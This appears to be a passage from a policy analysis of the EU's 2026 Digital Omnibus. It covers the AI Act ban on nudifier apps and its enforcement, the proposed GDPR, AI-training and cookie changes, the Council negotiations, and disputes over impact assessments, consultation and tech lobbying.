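The wording adds to this incentive. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned output, while the recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A cautious company will probably follow the stricter standard in Article 5. No technology company is known to have taken a public position on this wording.

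Open-source models, which anyone can download and change, are a particularly difficult case because the provider cannot update copies on other people's computers. Under the recitals, the provider therefore only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The provider is also not responsible for results that require significant technical modification. Retraining a model on pornographic images would probably count as significant and switching off a filter in the settings probably would not, but many cases will fall in between.

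Safety testers can check whether a model makes fake nudes by using photos of adults who have agreed to take part, but they have no such option when testing for child abuse material. The recitals mention testing for this material as a legitimate use, but only where a defence applies under national law. A company that tests its model in several EU countries may therefore need separate legal advice in each.

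The rights groups also argue that the ban focuses on body parts and whether a person is identifiable, when the real issue for adult victims is consent. Consent is decisive for the kinds of images the ban covers, but the groups' criticism is fair for images it doesn't cover, such as the colleague in underwear. Making consent the only test would close that gap, but it would also widen the ban and require companies to judge which pictures are sexual. That would make the groups' other concern, overbroad definitions, harder to resolve.

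### The review procedure in Article 112

Article 112 of the AI Act already required the Commission to assess once a year whether the Act's list of bans needs changing. The rights groups say legislators sidestepped this procedure by adding the new bans to a bill that was supposed to contain only technical simplification. In their view, a proper review would have examined which rules work best against such tools and consulted the people most affected.

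A review could not have banned anything by itself, however, because the Commission would still have had to propose a bill, and Parliament and the Council would have had to pass it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban, and Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws. The legislators could act without waiting for the Commission by amending a bill already under negotiation.

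Adding the ban to the omnibus was probably also faster than proposing a separate bill. At the 20-month average that DIGITALEUROPE cited, one proposed in March 2026 would have passed in November 2027. But a short bill with broad support can pass much faster, and the one postponing the sustainability-reporting duties took only seven weeks. A new ban takes more careful drafting than changing a deadline, but legislators could at least have tried a separate bill.

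The lack of preparation delayed official guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans only on 2 December, the day they took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Sex workers, researchers and health organisations can now explain how the ban affects them, but the guidelines cannot change the ban's wording. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

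Legislators had cited missing guidance as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but they let the bans start without guidance. This is defensible for nudifier apps, because their makers already know what the apps are for. Providers of general image models have more reason to complain, because they had to decide for themselves which safeguards were adequate.

The groups also object that legislators chose this harm and left others alone. For example, the AI Act still allows emotion-recognition tools in policing and migration. EU companies can also develop and export systems that they may not sell in the EU. The new bans appear to leave the export gap open, because they cover only offering a system in the EU or using it. Under the recitals, providers may continue to develop the technical capability.

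These omissions support the groups' warning that one popular ban should not make the whole AI Omnibus look like a law that protects rights, though they do not make the ban on nudifier apps wrong. The groups also point out that the wider simplification drive could weaken data protection and other safeguards that help people detect and challenge this kind of abuse.

### Enforcement in the first days

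A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Stanciuc reported. These are the highest fines in the AI Act. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the Commission's press release.

National authorities will deal with most independent nudifier apps. If one suspects a breach in a system that only the Commission's AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will, and victims' images may keep circulating during that time.

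The European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for AI that Meta and Google build into their largest platforms, and usually for chatbots and image tools based on the companies' own models. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) therefore overstates the role of the AI Office of Ireland, a national authority founded five months earlier. The article expects the Irish office to be at the forefront because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

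The Commission first questioned the companies through which people find nudifier apps. On 2 December it requested information from Meta, from Apple about its App Store, and from Google about its app store and search engine. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because these services distribute or advertise other companies' apps. The Commission asked how the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law.

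That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudifier websites were still online in the EU, according to a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The only site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. NewsIreland.EU reported that the sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. The visits show that demand is large, though they don't measure how many fake images were made.

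Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A check on the first day is too early to judge the authorities, but it shows that most of these operators did not leave the EU market voluntarily, although the law had been public since July. Fines may have little effect on operators with no assets in the EU, so enforcement could depend heavily on whether search engines stop leading people to their sites.

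## The proposed changes to the GDPR and cookie rules

In December 2026 the Data Omnibus was still a bill. Amnesty International, EDRi and seven other rights groups had warned in June that the AI Omnibus would serve as a model for it. During the year, governments removed some of the changes that rights groups feared most and later brought one back, so a criticism of one version may not apply to the next.

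The Commission published its proposal in November 2025. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, then wrote several compromise drafts. The first was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Ireland took over in July, and the governments agreed on a position on 21 October.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, shows what they were arguing about in June. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, describes the October position in detail. The main differences are these:

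| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | Council position, 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised data | Narrower definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, separate article | Definition unchanged, clearer separate article |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New article | Recital only | New article |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | Exception with conditions | Exception with stricter wording | Exception for incidental leftovers |
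| Access requests | Easier to refuse | Easier to refuse, burden of proof disputed | Easier to refuse if unfounded or excessive |
| Browser privacy signals | Websites must respect them | Dropped | Dropped |
| Wait before a website may ask again | Six months | Six months | Four months |

### When pseudonymised data counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to data about people who can be identified. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and whoever has the key can turn the codes back into names. The dispute is whether such data is also personal for a company without the key.

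In 2025, in a case concerning the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether records are personal data for a company depends on whether it can realistically identify the people in them. Lawyers call this the relative approach, because the same records can be personal data for one company and not for another.

A supermarket chain might replace the names in its loyalty-card records with codes, keep the key to the codes and give the records to a start-up that trains software to predict demand. Under current law, the start-up can argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy. But it might be able to identify shoppers by combining the records with other data, such as social-media posts about where they were, so a cautious start-up will follow the GDPR anyway.

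The three sets of rules would treat the records as follows:

| Step | GDPR now | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain keeps the records and the key | GDPR applies | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| The start-up, which cannot identify shoppers, trains its software | GDPR probably does not apply, but the start-up bears the risk of error | GDPR does not apply | GDPR does not apply |
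| The start-up sells the records to an advertiser that can identify shoppers | GDPR applies to the sale and the advertiser, by case law | GDPR applies to the advertiser, but the start-up could argue that it does not apply to the sale | GDPR applies to the sale and the advertiser |

The Council's version closely resembles wording that Germany and Sweden proposed in June with Danish support. It also keeps the GDPR in force for any company that handles data on another's behalf, such as the chain's cloud provider. If the start-up keeps the records to itself, it would gain certainty rather than a new freedom.

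In a March analysis, EDRi (2026) objected to changing the definition of personal data because the same dataset could then be personal data for one company but not for another. The Court's ruling already allows this, so EDRi is partly objecting to existing law. Its concern about data passing through many companies is stronger. Czechia, which wants a more ambitious reform, also warned in June that companies could misuse the new rule through "artificial chains of controllers", meaning a series of companies set up so that none appears able to identify anyone.

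In FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a letter of 24 June, data-marketing, start-up and technology associations complained that the June draft left unclear when the GDPR applied, and asked the Council to write the relative approach into law. The October position largely does so.

It leaves the European Data Protection Board to explain how companies should pseudonymise and anonymise data. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) had criticised the Council in June for giving more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Czechia called binding rules on this point a red line. The Board can change its advice faster than legislators can amend a law, but a company that follows non-binding advice can still lose in court.

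### Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training

An online marketplace might want to train a customer-service assistant on ten years of messages between buyers and sellers. Under the current rules, it can try to rely on legitimate interest, but it would have to show that it needs the personal data, for instance because anonymised messages would not work as well. When weighing its interest against users' rights, it would also have to consider whether someone who complained about a broken lamp could have expected their message to be used this way. KIberblick reports that companies often train AI on this basis, but lawyers dispute whether they may.

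The Commission's proposed Article 88c would have confirmed that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have had to weigh their users' rights, and they could not have relied on the article where another law required consent. Users would have had an unconditional right to object.

The Council's version, now Article 88bis, also confirms that AI can be a legitimate interest. It requires safeguards and refers to the GDPR's existing right to object. That right depends on a person's particular situation, and a company can override it if it has compelling grounds. A seller who does not want to help train an AI would therefore have had a stronger right to object under the Commission's proposal.

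Under either version, the marketplace could start training with less fear that a regulator would reject legitimate interest in principle. noyb and KIberblick disagree about how much else would change. In *AI* (2026), a reaction dated 23 October, noyb claims that the Council's text would make using personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that companies' interests would typically override people's rights. KIberblick expects the weighing of interests to remain, because the GDPR provision that the new article refers to includes it.

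KIberblick's reading fits that structure better. But noyb's concern has some basis, because courts usually assume that legislators add an article for a reason. A company could therefore argue that Article 88bis must do more than repeat what companies may already do, and so must tip the balance in favour of AI. Legislators could prevent that argument by stating in the article that it creates no presumption in the company's favour.

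The Council's second draft, dated 15 April, rejected the clause (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EU's data protection authorities had been willing to accept it with safeguards. By June only a recital on the subject remained. An Irish draft of 3 September brought the article back, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026).

Germany and Czechia had pressed for the article's return. Germany argued that the recital would work only together with an article. It also wanted to delete the Commission's exception for laws that require consent. Czechia said that universities as well as companies saw the article as a practical measure.

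The AI Chamber, a Central European business group, and twelve other organisations made a similar case to the Council in *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a letter that the Hungarian digital association IVSZ posted in September. They argued that a recital would let regulators in different countries reach different conclusions. In their view, small developers in Central and Eastern Europe already face long, costly and uncertain legal assessments that discourage them from building AI in the EU. The associations behind the June letter warned that companies would otherwise have to train on smaller, less diverse datasets, making their AI worse.

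The argument about differing interpretations is persuasive, since 27 countries have their own regulators. The argument that AI development will leave Europe is harder to judge, because neither letter cites a project that a company moved or abandoned for this reason.

noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls the clause "digital expropriation" and says it mainly benefits large American companies that have collected data for decades. noyb adds that it would cover people who were never customers of an AI company. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) had quoted a similar warning from Schrems about the Irish draft in September.

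The clause would apply to both the Hungarian start-up and Google. The start-up might gain more from legal certainty because it has fewer lawyers, but it would still lack Google's data. The claim that the clause would help Europe catch up therefore depends on whether legal doubt or a shortage of data is holding European companies back, and the letters do not show which.

Several governments also had doubts. Ströbele Romero reported on 6 October that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real people's data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected because the GDPR is supposed to be neutral between technologies. Without that neutrality, a company could find it easier to justify analysing customers' messages with AI than with conventional software, even if the effect on customers were the same.

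### Sensitive data left in training sets

The marketplace's archive will inevitably contain some sensitive data. For example, a buyer may have written that they could not collect a parcel because of chemotherapy. Legitimate interest does not lift the GDPR's ban on using such data, so a strict regulator could object to the whole training project because of a few messages like this.

The Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets despite a company's efforts to avoid it. The Council's October position keeps a narrow version, under which a company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete what it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must prevent the data from appearing in the AI's answers or reaching anyone else. Article 4a of the AI Act, by contrast, allows companies to use sensitive data deliberately, but only to detect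 and correct bias.

In their September letter, the AI Chamber and its co-signatories objected that companies would have to identify sensitive data to avoid it. To find the message about chemotherapy, the marketplace would have to scan everyone's messages for signs of illness, religion or sexual orientation, which is itself intrusive. But without a duty to look, a company could leave large amounts of sensitive data in its training set and call it incidental. Filters that automatically delete messages that seem sensitive, without showing them to staff, would reduce the problem but would also remove some harmless messages.

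The same letter criticised the draft because the exception would not cover anything users enter while an AI system is in operation. If a customer told the marketplace's finished assistant about their diabetes, the company could not rely on the exception and would need another, such as the customer's explicit consent. The associations point out that a company cannot control what people tell a chatbot. But it can decide whether to store the conversation and train on it.

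EDRi, by contrast, warns that the Data Omnibus could weaken the protection of sensitive data. In June, Czechia argued that the exception was already too narrow and opposed a requirement of strict necessity. The October wording is closer to what rights groups wanted than to what the AI Chamber asked for, although many rights groups would prefer no new exception.

### Access requests and automated decisions

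Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them without giving a reason. The company can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that the request is.

The Commission wanted to make it easier to refuse requests that abuse this right. In June, Germany and Poland proposed that a company should need only "reasonable grounds to believe", based on objective circumstances, that a request was excessive or made with abusive intent. Germany argued that the reform would otherwise simplify nothing, since companies can rarely prove what someone intended. Germany wanted the rule on abusive intent to apply only to access requests, while Czechia wanted it to cover all GDPR rights.

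A courier dismissed after falling ill might ask for the data behind the company's shift-planning system before going to court. Under the current rule, the company would struggle to refuse. Under the German and Polish wording, it could try to argue that making the request shortly before a lawsuit is a sign of abuse. The courier could complain to a regulator, but might miss the deadline for the lawsuit while waiting. EDRi cited workers who ask how their employer assigns shifts as an example of people who could be affected.

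The October position also makes it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. KIberblick notes that the Council's press release does not make clear how far this goes. That will depend on the burden of proof. A recital confirming that preparing a lawsuit is not abuse would protect people like the courier.

The dispute over automated decisions has become less active. The GDPR lets a company make an important decision about someone entirely by computer only if the person explicitly consents, a specific law allows it, or it is necessary for a contract. An online lender that automatically rejects applicants may struggle to prove necessity if an employee could have checked the applications instead. Under the Commission's proposal, the decision could have counted as necessary even if an employee could have made it.

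The first Council draft removed this change, as EDRi noted in March. In Parliament, the lead committees' draft report of 25 June largely preserved the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The change is therefore unlikely to become law unless one of the two institutions revives it. EDRi still warned in July that automated decisions, such as those on housing or credit applications, could become easier to justify. More than 20 civil-society groups had also raised access rights and automated decisions in a letter to the Council, according to EPIC's *Council of the EU Must Prevent GDPR Changes From Eroding Privacy Rights* (2026).

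### Cookie consent and browser signals

The Commission proposed to move the cookie rules from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR and let people state their choice once, in a browser setting. Websites would have had to respect that choice, and large browser makers would have had four years to offer the setting.

The Council dropped both ideas. Its position keeps the cookie rules where they are but adds cases in which a website does not have to ask. It would treat common uses as follows:

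| What the website does | Consent needed under the Council position? |
|---|---|
| Remembers what is in a shopping basket | No |
| Counts its own visitors anonymously | No |
| Measures how often an advert for boots appeared next to a hiking article, without profiling | No |
| Protects its service or the user's device from attacks | No |
| Lets an analytics company combine visitor data with other sources | Yes |
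| Follows people across other websites to choose adverts | Yes |

A small museum that only counts its visitors could remove its cookie banner, but a news site funded by personalised advertising would have to keep one. Such sites have the strongest reason to make refusal difficult, though the Council requires them to let users refuse with a single click.

After a user refuses cookies, a website would have to wait four months before asking again, instead of the six the Commission proposed. Someone who always refuses could see the same site's banner three times a year instead of twice. Germany wanted a three-month wait, which would allow four requests a year. It also wanted further exceptions that would let sites ask earlier.

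*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that browser signals were the only part of the Commission's plan that civil-society groups welcomed. EDRi called them "possibly the only true simplification for the people" but wanted them to cover apps and operating systems too, without broad exceptions.

Much of the advertising and media industry opposed the new cookie articles. In a letter of 1 June, *Ensuring that the Digital Omnibus Truly Delivers Simplification* (Alliance Digitale, 2026), companies warned that the articles would cause legal uncertainty, technical complexity and economic harm. Broadcasters and publishers also asked ministers to reject them, according to *Concern expressed over EU Digital Omnibus* (Mann, 2026). The associations that wrote to the Council on 24 June welcomed the removal of the signals because they would have given more power to "a handful of gatekeeper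 browsers".

The concern about browsers is reasonable, since Google makes the most widely used browser, also sells advertising, and could design the choice to put competing advertisers at a disadvantage. But legislators could have required a neutral design with the same wording in every browser. Publishers would still have a financial reason to object, because many people will probably refuse tracking if they can do so once for all websites.

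BusinessEurope (2026) complained in an open letter of 27 May that the Council was removing the AI clause because it had no impact assessment, but keeping the signals, which had none either. After the Council dropped the signals too, EDRi made the opposite complaint about the remaining changes.

Even the Council's smaller reform would give governments 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law. If the EU adopted the Data Omnibus at the end of 2027, people might not notice a difference until the end of 2029.

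### Who wanted to delay the deal in June

The Council had planned to agree on its position at the end of June 2026. But eight governments asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech ICT industry association AAVIT. Germany led the group, which also included Poland, Czechia, Italy, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria. These countries have about half of the EU's population, which is enough to block a decision, since that takes at least four governments representing just over 35%. The Council therefore had no agreed position in July, when the AI Omnibus became law.

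EDRi claimed on 16 July that some industry groups had wanted this delay because the draft did not deregulate enough, and letters from business groups confirm this. On 3 June, the German industry federation BDI and more than a dozen other national business organisations urged governments to oppose a quick agreement (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They said the draft diluted the Commission's proposal so much that it might add complexity. On 11 June, some 30 associations warned against "half measures" in DIGITALEUROPE's letter *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026).

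AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE then welcomed the postponement, which AAVIT called a limited but tangible success for their campaign. Business groups told Politico at the same time that simplification was too slow, but they preferred a later law with more relief to an earlier one with less. They also pointed out that Parliament would not be ready before early 2027, so waiting a few months would not delay the final negotiations.

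The letters' influence on the governments is harder to establish. Associations from all eight countries signed at least one of the June letters, but so did federations from France, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, whose governments are not on AAVIT's list. Germany had also made many of the same demands, and noted in its comments that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might raise the Council's lack of ambition with other EU leaders.

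The governments that wanted more time disagreed about trade secrets under the Data Act, which requires makers of connected products to share data with users and other companies. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. Czechia opposed the June draft's changes on trade secrets because companies could have used them too widely to refuse access to data. DIGITALEUROPE asked for data sharing to be voluntary, and cited a Commission estimate that complying with the Act would cost €235 million a year, plus €410 million at the start.

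The business associations behind the 24 June letter asked for a single EU entry point for breach notifications instead of 27 national ones. But Czechia insisted on a national system it could adapt to its needs, and Germany wanted more flexibility for national circumstances. The October position provides for one entry point per country.

That position would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and they would have to notify the regulator only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. A bakery that accidentally emails its customer list to a supplier would probably no longer have to report it. The regulator would learn less about companies that repeatedly make small mistakes.

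The delay helped those who had asked for it. Between June and October, the AI clause was restored and the rule on pseudonymised data moved closer to what Germany and Sweden wanted. The AI Chamber's other demands were less successful, especially those on sensitive data.

### The October vote and the work in Parliament

Germany's last major demand nearly caused another delay. In July the German government had proposed a new category of "low-risk" processors, which would entirely exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. About a week before 6 October, it stopped another vote in the Council and introduced the idea there, Ströbele Romero reported. Observers considered it unrealistic, and even some of Germany's allies did not support it. A company's size or sector is a poor guide to its risk, as the rights groups had argued about the AI Act's relief for small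 mid-caps.

The other governments went ahead on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl. noyb writes that the Council approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany". Germany did support the clause, and had campaigned for it since at least June, but noyb's wording misleadingly suggests that it voted for the position. Germany's remaining objections included trade secrets and cookies.

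Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Her claim is reasonable for personal data in general, since the Council kept the existing definition and dropped the Commission's broadest changes. It is less convincing for AI training, because the Council restored the Commission's clause without the unconditional right to object.

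Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027. The two members in charge want very different results. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

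Salla has also suggested including European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. The suggestion partly acknowledges noyb's point about who would benefit from the AI clause. But Article 88bis has no known payment rule, and a payment negotiated between governments would not give people any more control over their data.

EDRi reported in July that Kaljurand and Salla's draft report left out some issues because the political groups disagreed. Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. The trilogues can start only once Parliament has voted.

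## Disputes over evidence, consultation and lobbying

The European Commission proposed both halves of the Digital Omnibus without an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares several ways of solving a problem before proposing a law. Rights groups say that the Commission had no good reason to skip this step and that it listened mainly to companies. However, some of the strongest evidence about such practices concerns an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules.

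### What the Commission's guidelines require

The Commission's Better Regulation guidelines require it to carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation if a bill is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and there are different options to choose from. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) explains that the Commission may depart from these requirements for good reasons, such as "political urgency". If it does, it must present its evidence in a separate document within three months.

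Niestadt notes that, under an agreement between the Commission, Parliament and the Council, bills in the Commission's work programme should generally have an impact assessment. The Commission had announced the digital omnibus in its 2025 programme.

For the high-risk rules, an assessment could have compared a fixed delay, a delay tied to the standards, and a start on the original date with fines postponed. It would have estimated how much each option would save companies and how each would affect people such as job applicants.

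### The April letter and the Commission's justification

In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 15 April just before the trilogues started, 41 organisations and experts asked the EU institutions to reject the AI Omnibus. They wrote that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, followed no proper review process and held no adequate public consultation, even though its changes were far more than technical. They also criticised Parliament's plan for Annex I, which, according to the full letter on EDRi's website, would have added thirteen delegated acts to a law that the bill was supposed to simplify.

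The European Commission had justified its approach in the proposal itself, calling the amendments "technical in nature" and saying there were no options that an impact assessment could meaningfully compare.

This is true of some amendments, such as the one that lets outside assessment bodies submit a single application. The claim is hard to defend for the delay, the registration duty and the training duty, because Parliament and the Council later chose different options for all three. The savings estimates also suggest that the bill was more than technical. According to Niestadt, the Commission expected ending companies' training duty to save €222.75 million a year, just over half of the maximum total of €429.5 million. It expected the delay to save between €68 million and €204 million. Legislators kept a weaker training duty, so much of the expected saving from ending it may never materialise.

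The Commission did not expect the AI Omnibus to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would have to meet the same requirements. This reasoning leaves out the exemption for older systems, which the delay extends to more products.

The delay had to become law before August 2026, but the Commission did not claim urgency. It could have done so and proposed the delay separately, leaving time to assess the other changes properly. This would also have avoided what DIGITALEUROPE called the "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic.

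Instead of an impact assessment, the Commission wrote a staff working document on the reasons for the amendments, their expected savings and stakeholders' views. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) covers both the AI and data bills, and the Council received it the day after the Commission published the bills. It often builds on the 2021 impact assessment for the original AI Act, but Niestadt notes that it also says several compliance costs could be higher than the Commission estimated then. The Commission had reason to do a new assessment if the old estimates were out of date.

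Organisations other than rights groups also wanted an impact assessment. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, called for a full one because of the package's major impact on business practices and fundamental rights. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, said the Commission's reasoning could not be accepted "under any circumstances". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* said it was too late to assess the AI Omnibus, but noted that members of Parliament could still request an assessment of the main changes in the Data Omnibus. Parliament has done this before, for bills against migrant smuggling.

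### Whom the Commission consulted

The rights groups' complaint about consultation needs some qualification, because anyone could comment before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission lists these exercises, all from 2025:

| Consultation | Dates | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Three public consultations on AI, cybersecurity and data initiatives, with questions about simplification | 9 April to 20 July | 718 |
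| Call for evidence on the digital package | 16 September to 14 October | 513 |
| Panel for small and medium-sized firms | 4 September to 16 October | 106 |
| "Reality check" on companies' and others' experience with the rules | Not given | Not given |

In the call for evidence, NGOs and citizens disputed the need for a new timetable, but they could not comment on the amendments because the Commission had not yet published them. On 29 October, two weeks after the call closed, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission said it was not considering a pause in the AI rules. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed postponing the most important ones.

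Reality checks are closed meetings in which the Commission asks invited participants how rules work in practice. ECNL says the Commission invited mainly the private sector to the meetings on the digital package, and EDRi and its partners say the Commission relied heavily on these meetings. Neither gives a count. In October 2025, a member of the public asked the Commission's digital department which organisations had attended, according to correspondence on the website AsktheEU (2025). The department extended its deadline for replying, and the requester objected that the proposal was due soon.

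The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* reports that businesses made up 71.1% of participants in "implementation dialogues" and civil society 11.3%. These figures make the groups' claim more plausible but do not prove it, because implementation dialogues are a different kind of meeting and cover many policy areas. A business majority would be reasonable at a meeting about confusing forms, for example, but it is a problem if the same meeting helps decide whether the public should lose access to information, because the people who use that information are not there to explain why they need it.

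The rights groups also say the Commission did not properly use the Advisory Forum, a body of industry, civil society and research representatives set up under the AI Act to advise on the law. ECNL reported in May 2026 that the forum did not yet exist, so the Commission could not have consulted it in 2025. However, the Commission is also responsible for appointing the forum's members.

### What the Ombudsman examined

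On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other urgent bills. The finding covers three cases: the first omnibus, on sustainability rules; two bills against migrant smuggling; and a 2024 change to farming policy.

In all three cases, the Commission skipped the impact assessment on grounds of urgency. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that any bill could qualify if its leadership wished. The Commission could produce only an email that gave no reason for the decision on the sustainability omnibus, and no written decision at all for the other two. It published the evidence for the farming bill seven months after the bill became law.

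The Commission replied that its guidelines are not legally binding. The Ombudsman answered that an institution that publishes rules for itself limits its discretion and cannot ignore them without giving good reasons.

Only part of this criticism carries over to the Digital Omnibus, as a comparison with the sustainability omnibus shows:

| | Sustainability omnibus | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
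| Reason for having no impact assessment | Urgency | Technical changes with no options to compare |
| Open call for comments on the planned bill | No | Yes, for four weeks |
| Closed meetings with invited participants | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on earlier impact assessments | Yes | Yes |
| Ombudsman's finding | Maladministration | None |

The more relevant question for the Digital Omnibus is whether the Commission can avoid an impact assessment by calling substantial changes technical. The Ombudsman did not have to decide this, because nobody disputed that the three sets of bills would normally have needed an impact assessment.

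The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, is more relevant to the digital dispute. The Commission had promised better records and explanations, and had announced in April that a call for evidence would be its main way of consulting on urgent bills. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough, because such a call comes before the Commission has worked out its preferred options. The call on the digital package had the same weakness.

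In April, the Commission also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which aim to make a law work better without significantly changing its objectives. The Ombudsman could not yet tell whether these would face weaker requirements. If they do, another bill like the AI Omnibus could qualify for them, because the Commission could easily describe it as a targeted initiative.

### Transparency International EU's study

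Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined lobbying on the sustainability omnibus in *By invitation only*, an October study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. They combined published records of meetings held by the Commission and members of Parliament, up to 1 October 2026, with data from the EU's lobby register. They also obtained the list of participants in a closed roundtable that the Commission held on 6 February 2025 instead of a public consultation. They received the list 17 months after the roundtable.

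Of the 110 organisations on it, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 described themselves as NGOs. Twelve were not in the lobby register. Although relief for small firms was one of the bill's main justifications, such firms were also rare in the wider meeting data. They and their associations accounted for less than 4% of the meetings held by Dombrovskis, his staff and Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the bill.

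The authors warn of "policy capture", in which a narrow set of interests gets the policy it wants. Their figures show unequal access, but not that this access influenced policy. More direct evidence comes from ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the EU had modified one of the laws "because of our advocacy". This claim is not conclusive either, since companies have a reason to exaggerate their lobbying success.

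The study identifies a gap in the transparency rules that affects both omnibuses. Senior Commission officials do not have to publish a meeting with lobbyists if the Commission asked for the meeting to gather information, so the Commission can keep private who attended a reality check unless someone formally requests the list. The study does not show who attended the digital reality checks, and its detailed meeting counts do not cover the people who led the digital bills.

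### How much technology companies spend on lobbying

Rights groups and their allies cite several figures for technology lobbying that seem to contradict each other. The differences come mainly from whom they cover:

| Yearly spending on EU lobbying | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023 | The whole digital industry |
| €73 million | Only technology lobbyists that each spend more than €1 million |
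| €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier | The ten biggest spenders in the industry |
| €7 million | Amazon |

The first figure appears in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), a January analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, reported the second in June from a newer study by the same groups. Euronews reported the third. The Amazon figure is in Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to "simplify" tech laws will roll back our rights*, which does not specify the year.

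The campaigners' totals rely on what organisations declare in the EU's lobby register. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) itself warns that the register is full of inaccurate data. Of 175 organisations that declared at least €1 million, at least 12 had implausibly high figures. Other organisations may be missing because, as Freund notes, registration is not legally mandatory. The upward trend is credible, but the exact amounts are not reliable. The totals also cover lobbying on every EU law, so they do not show how much companies spent on the Digital Omnibus.

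The figures for meetings have a similar limit because they cover the first half of 2025, before the call for evidence on the digital package opened. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) summarises the two groups' finding that large technology companies held an average of three lobby meetings a day in that period, with AI the most common topic.

The January analysis also reports that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term. Some of the increase may be due to better records, since Parliament required only some members to publish such meetings until late 2023, and to the far right winning more seats in 2024. The link to the Digital Omnibus is clearer for one week in December 2025, when Meta met four far-right members and most of the published entries mentioned the package.

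### Similar wording and the industry's reply

The two groups' comparison of lobby papers with the Commission's proposal is more informative than the spending figures. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to stop requiring registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to do so for systems exempt under Article 6(3). Before the Commission drafted Article 4a, Google and the Information Technology Industry Council had asked for permission to use sensitive data to counter bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

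These matches show that the Commission proposed changes that large companies wanted, but not that it did so because they asked. The data protection authorities also supported, in principle, the wider use of sensitive data to counter bias. The two groups themselves consider the insurance industry's lobbying decisive for the proposed change on automated decisions. The comparison also focuses on successful requests. Meta, for example, wanted to pause the whole AI Act, which the Commission did not propose, and legislators later refused to end the registration duty.

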